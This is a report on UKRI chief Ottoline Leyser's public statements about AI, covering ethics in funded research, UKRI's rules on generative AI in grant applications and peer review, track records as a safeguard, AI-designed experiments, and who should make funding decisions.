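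As in the 2022 strategy, UKRI states most of its aims for AI without numbers. It promises "measurable productivity gains", for example, but does not say how large they should be. It also still takes its direction from the government, and the new document follows the action plan, the industrial strategy, the AI for Science Strategy and a plan for computing.

UKRI had planned to deliver much of its AI strategy in partnership with DSIT, but the government broke up DSIT five months later. Responsibility for national AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, according to *Machinery of Government changes*. UKRI therefore now has to follow one department's AI policy using money from another.

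## Leyser on AI as a field of research and as a tool for researchers

Leyser gave her fullest public account of AI at the parliamentary hearings of June and October 2025. Before that, she had contributed short statements to government press releases. She wanted AI researchers to think about ethics from the start and regulators to set rules for each use of AI. She was relaxed about applicants using AI to write grant applications and even to generate the ideas in them, as long as people chose what to fund.

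### The 2023 statements on trustworthy AI

On 14 June 2023 ministers announced funding for AI research, most of it for a consortium led by the University of Southampton. In the UK government's announcement, *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*, Leyser said that UKRI was supporting AI that is "useful, trustworthy and trusted", as a foundation for new industries, products and services. She said that partnerships between disciplines would build responsible innovation into the work as it progressed.

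Her three adjectives set different requirements, because people can trust a system that does not deserve it or refuse to use one that does. Some of the projects dealt with this directly, including 42 feasibility studies in businesses on tools for assessing AI's fairness, transparency, privacy and security. Others just applied AI, for example to breed Miscanthus, a grass grown for fuel.

Leyser's next statement came on 31 October 2023, the day before the government's international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's *Britain to be made AI match-fit with £118 million skills package*, she said the UK needed people who could apply AI to a "broad spectrum of challenges", such as healthy ageing and sustainable agriculture, and ensure its "responsible and trustworthy adoption". The 12 doctoral centres named that day fit both aims. Several cover health, food or the environment,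 and one at York trains students to keep autonomous systems safe for as long as the systems are in use.

These quotations were prepared for good-news announcements, so they are better evidence of UKRI's public line than of how Leyser would defend it under questioning, as she had to in June 2025.

### Hospitals, grocery sorting and blanket rules

Allison Gardner had sat on panels that judged AI projects, mostly for the National Institute for Health and Care Research, and had led a project on the ethical funding of AI. She told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that many AI projects in health stop after the pilot stage because nobody has planned how to monitor and govern the system once it is in use. Some teams had applied for another £100,000 to fix this and been turned down. She asked how UKRI made sure that the AI it funded was ethical and trustworthy.

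Over several answers, Leyser made an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The ethical questions depend on the use. AI in health raises very different ones from AI that sorts groceries.
2. No single set of ethical rules can therefore suit every AI project.
3. Researchers have to work out the issues in their own project from the start, and UKRI asks its reviewers and panels to judge how well they have done so.
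4. Regulation has to be specific too. In some settings people need to know exactly how a system reached its recommendation, and in others this matters less.
5. Regulators and buyers must do their part, because UKRI has no authority over how, say, the pension system uses AI.

She added that UKRI had funded major national programmes to help researchers and companies with AI ethics. In her view, good rules give people the confidence to adopt something new, so she did not see regulation as an obstacle to innovation. She considered ethics a property of the whole system and said "you cannot anchor it in one part".

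The first step is convincing, but the second proves less than Leyser needed. It shows that applicants can't all give the same answers, but UKRI could still ask them the same questions. Gardner had suggested that application forms ask researchers how they would deal with bias, which standards they would follow and what would happen after deployment. A hospital team and a grocery company could both answer those questions, in different ways. UKRI already asks about ethics in every application, so it evidently thinks a general question can be useful.

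Onwurah asked whether applicants had to say that their research would use AI. She gave the example of a study of children's emotional responses to their teachers, in which AI might infer the children's feelings from their eye movements. Leyser said the rules for research on human subjects would require such a study to describe its methods in full, including any AI. Other applicants must explain how they will do their research, but UKRI does not specifically require them to flag AI, which she said was now everywhere. Not requiring this is sensible for literature searches, but for anything riskier it relies on applicants and reviewers to spot problems without a question on the form.

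### Should a funder make sure that AI can be deployed?

Gardner then asked whether UKRI should be responsible for ensuring that what it funds is deployable. Leyser replied that "there are no good definitions of deployability, because those require the regulation". The definition would also differ from sector to sector. She said the government's Regulatory Innovation Office was looking at the problem.

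This is a fair answer for basic research, since nobody can say how a new algorithm will be used. It is less persuasive for projects close to use, especially in health. The press release that quoted Leyser in October 2023 also announced the launch of internationally recognised standards for AI in health, so applicants in that field had these to work towards. The teams Gardner described did not need a definition of "deployable" to see that someone would have to monitor their system. They needed a plan for monitoring and the money to carry it out, and a funder can ask for the plan and provide the money. The idea was not too vague for UKRI to fund, since it was then paying Heriot-Watt University to train PhD students in "dependable and deployable" AI for robots.

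Leyser had a better case when Gardner asked about AI assurance, which means checking that a system works as it should and giving others good reason to believe it does. She said UKRI's main role was to fund basic research on algorithms that are "inherently explainable", because this would make assurance easier. Assessors can check how such an algorithm reaches its decisions, whereas they have to judge other algorithms by test results, which may miss unusual cases.

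Research of this kind suits a public funder because the methods could be useful in many sectors. It would not rescue the stalled pilots, though, because a hospital still has to monitor an explainable system and the research will take years.

All of this concerns harm from a particular system in a particular use. Leyser did not mention catastrophic risk from AI or alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend) in either press statement, her exchange with Gardner or her evidence to the Lords. No statement by her on either subject has come to light. Nobody in those exchanges asked her about these risks, so her silence does not show that she dismissed them. Her case for regulating AI use by use does leave a gap, since a danger that comes from a model's general abilities may not fall within any one sector regulator's remit.

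### UKRI's rules on AI in applications and reviews

Leyser told the Commons committee that UKRI asks applicants to say whether they have used AI to produce their application, and does not let peer reviewers use it to produce their reviews. She said UKRI bans this because applications are confidential and entering one into an AI tool may make it public, and because it wants the reviewer's opinion, "not the opinion of some AI".

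The policy dates from September 2024, when Leyser led UKRI, according to its *Use of generative AI in application preparation and assessment* (2024). The version in force in July 2026, *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, is a little looser than her summary.

| | Allowed without a declaration | Allowed, with a declaration expected | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
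| **Applicants** | Translating into English, improving the English, formatting, cutting the length | Developing ideas or hypotheses, analysing data, comparing literature, writing code, generating an abstract | Generating an application or a section without human involvement; using AI in an interview; entering other people's personal data without their consent |
| **Reviewers and panel members** | Refining the language of a review, without entering any of the application | None | Using AI to understand, summarise or evaluate an application |

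Applicants do not have to declare their use of AI if they use it only to polish their prose, which was the use Leyser mentioned to MPs. A declaration does not affect the assessment, so honest applicants lose nothing by making one. Reviewers must not speculate about whether an applicant used AI. The declaration cannot filter out weak bids, and UKRI does not intend it to.

In October 2025 Leyser told the Science and Technology Select Committee that AI help with writing was a good thing. People had long worried that grants go to those who write well instead of those who do good science, and AI could make the competition fairer. But it also makes applying easier. UKRI's *Improving the funding service* says the funder wants researchers to spend less of their effort on "writing and assessing a growing number of applications", but does not say how much of the growth is due to AI.

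Lord Borwick raised the more serious problem of AI systems inventing references, which he thought would be scandalous in conventional research. Leyser explained that a model has learned that texts of this kind contain references, so it makes some up. She considered this inevitable with the algorithms of the time, but easy to catch, because anyone can check whether a paper exists. She said that people who put their name to a document are responsible for it, and that funders should sanction those who don't check.

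The Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, which UKRI, Wellcome and others revised in June 2026, lists faking references as a breach of research integrity. For misconduct involving AI, UKRI can reject an application, bar the person from applying again, even indefinitely, and reclaim unspent money.

Leyser was right that citations of non-existent papers are easy to spot. Checking whether a real paper supports the claim it is cited for is harder, because someone has to read and understand the paper.

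### Do track records protect the research councils?

Tom Adeyoola, the new head of Innovate UK, had told the Lords committee that AI could overtake its application process, which would have to be "rebuilt from the ground up". Baroness Walmsley asked Leyser whether the same was true of UKRI grants in general.

Leyser thought the research councils were in a much better position than Innovate UK, which receives bids from thousands of small companies and has few ways to check whether they can do what an AI has written for them. The councils mainly fund people in universities and research institutes, who supply a track record for themselves and their team. If the record shows that they can deliver, it matters less who wrote the application.

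Four in five Innovate UK applicants now use generative AI, according to the Innovation and Research Caucus' *Rebuilding the Assessment System*. Innovate UK has rewritten its assessment questions around five areas (why, what, how, commercial intent, and finance and value for money), but the redesign does not resolve the challenge of AI-written bids.

Track records are a good safeguard against fine applications from people who cannot do the work. They are most useful for assessing established professors and least useful for newcomers, who have little to show. They also work badly for people returning from industry or policy, whom Leyser most wanted to attract. She told the Lords that universities should be free to appoint "someone who has no publications".

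Her narrative CV may well be fairer than a list of papers, but it makes the difficulty worse because it is easier to embellish. A reviewer can check a list of papers in minutes, but an account of how someone supported their colleagues or influenced policy is harder to verify, and AI can write one fluently.

The peers did not put this objection to Leyser, but it points to a tension in her position. In *Ottoline Leyser*, an interview for Times Higher Education (Grove, 2025), she complained that the system values "a very limited number of things". A funder that relies on track records to guard against AI will be tempted to fall back on those same things, because publications and past grants are the easiest to confirm.

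Leyser could rightly reply that a council looks at the whole team, so experienced colleagues can vouch for a newcomer. But this helps newcomers in well-known groups most.

From October 2026, UKRI is also using interviews and other in-person verification to check higher-risk awards. This seems better than relying on track records alone, because a newcomer can show in an interview that they understand their own project. But interviews take time, and UKRI has also promised to halve its processing times by 2031, with a target of 90 days for applications to fund researchers' own ideas, as reported in Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026).

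### AI that designs better experiments

Leyser herself also asked when AI would be able to think of better experiments or more interesting hypotheses than the applicant, and whether it would matter. On whether it would matter, she said that if people are excited by the ideas and want the work to happen, "hurrah for AI in helping us". This is consistent with UKRI's rules, which allow applicants to use AI to develop hypotheses.

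In one field, the answer to "when" was within a year. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. They wrote eight research problems of the kind AI developers face, such as choosing training data. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a second AI, the same one for every model tested, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The model then plans another experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip or 120 hours have passed.

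For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the experts to read up on the field first. The experts then worked with the same coding assistant and limits, but without AI help in designing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt at each problem as the standard.

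Their main measure is a "compute multiplier":

compute multiplier = expert's computing time ÷ model's computing time, to reach the same score

If an expert needs 20 hours to reach a score and a model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. When their final scores differ, the multiplier is based on the time each took to reach the lower score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead could be small or very large.

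The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months, and that rate has not accelerated. The models have therefore recently improved more in how quickly they reach a good result than in how good their final result is.

This is far from showing that AI could write the best application to a research council. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models their problems, whereas an applicant has to find one worth solving. They also chose problems with quick feedback and clear scores, while a plant scientist may wait a season for the result of a field trial. The models could change their plans after every result, but applicants have to set out a programme before they have most of their results.

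Leyser has no known remarks on AI after October 2025, so her view of such results is unknown. She welcomed AI's ideas regardless of their quality, but did not discuss how they might affect competition between applicants. If everyone can get good hypotheses from the same few models, panels will have less reason to judge applicants by their ideas and more reason to judge them by their track records. Newcomers would then lose one of their best ways to compete.

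### Who decides what to fund

Leyser firmly opposed letting AI make funding decisions. She told the Lords that the point of research is to improve people's lives, so people should decide which projects to support, though they may want AI's help in working out how best to do it. Because her argument is about who is entitled to choose, it would still apply if AI became better than people at picking successful projects.

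Some evidence suggests that AI is not yet better than human experts at judging research proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. They used 92 pairs on which experienced researchers held confident views after discussing their disagreements. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human experts and 50% for a coin toss. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, the test rewards agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would turn out well.

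UKRI is about to face the same difficulty. Its measures from October 2026 include a trial with the UK Metascience Unit, which studies how well different ways of funding research work. The trial will compare AI's assessments of past applications with UKRI's actual decisions. The design is cautious, since no applicant's funding depends on it. But a close match would be reassuring only if the old decisions were good. Leyser thought that panels relied too heavily on publications, and an AI that matched their decisions would repeat that mistake.

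Her other worry about peer review was that panels settle on the average view. She described one remedy, the "golden ticket", which lets each panel member put through a favourite proposal even if everyone else on the panel hates it. Heavy use of AI could have the opposite effect, because if every panel consulted the same model, its biases would influence decisions in every discipline.

UKRI promises to keep human judgement central to funding decisions. In their joint statement, the Research Funders Policy Group say they do not use generative AI to make funding decisions, but may use secure versions of it to process applications. They describe their final decisions as "underpinned by human oversight". This is a weaker promise than Leyser's, because a person who approves a shortlist drawn up by AI is overseeing the decision but may never see the proposals the AI left out.

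Leyser was keener on using AI to run UKRI itself. She wanted UKRI to keep investing in "data, AI, and all the things that go with it". Onwurah had suggested in June that AI might reduce the reporting UKRI demands from researchers. Leyser agreed, and said UKRI was building in tools to collect information already available elsewhere. She did not expect the tools to replace the annual report, because UKRI also wants to know about public engagement, advice to policymakers and relationships with businesses, which researchers often have to report themselves.
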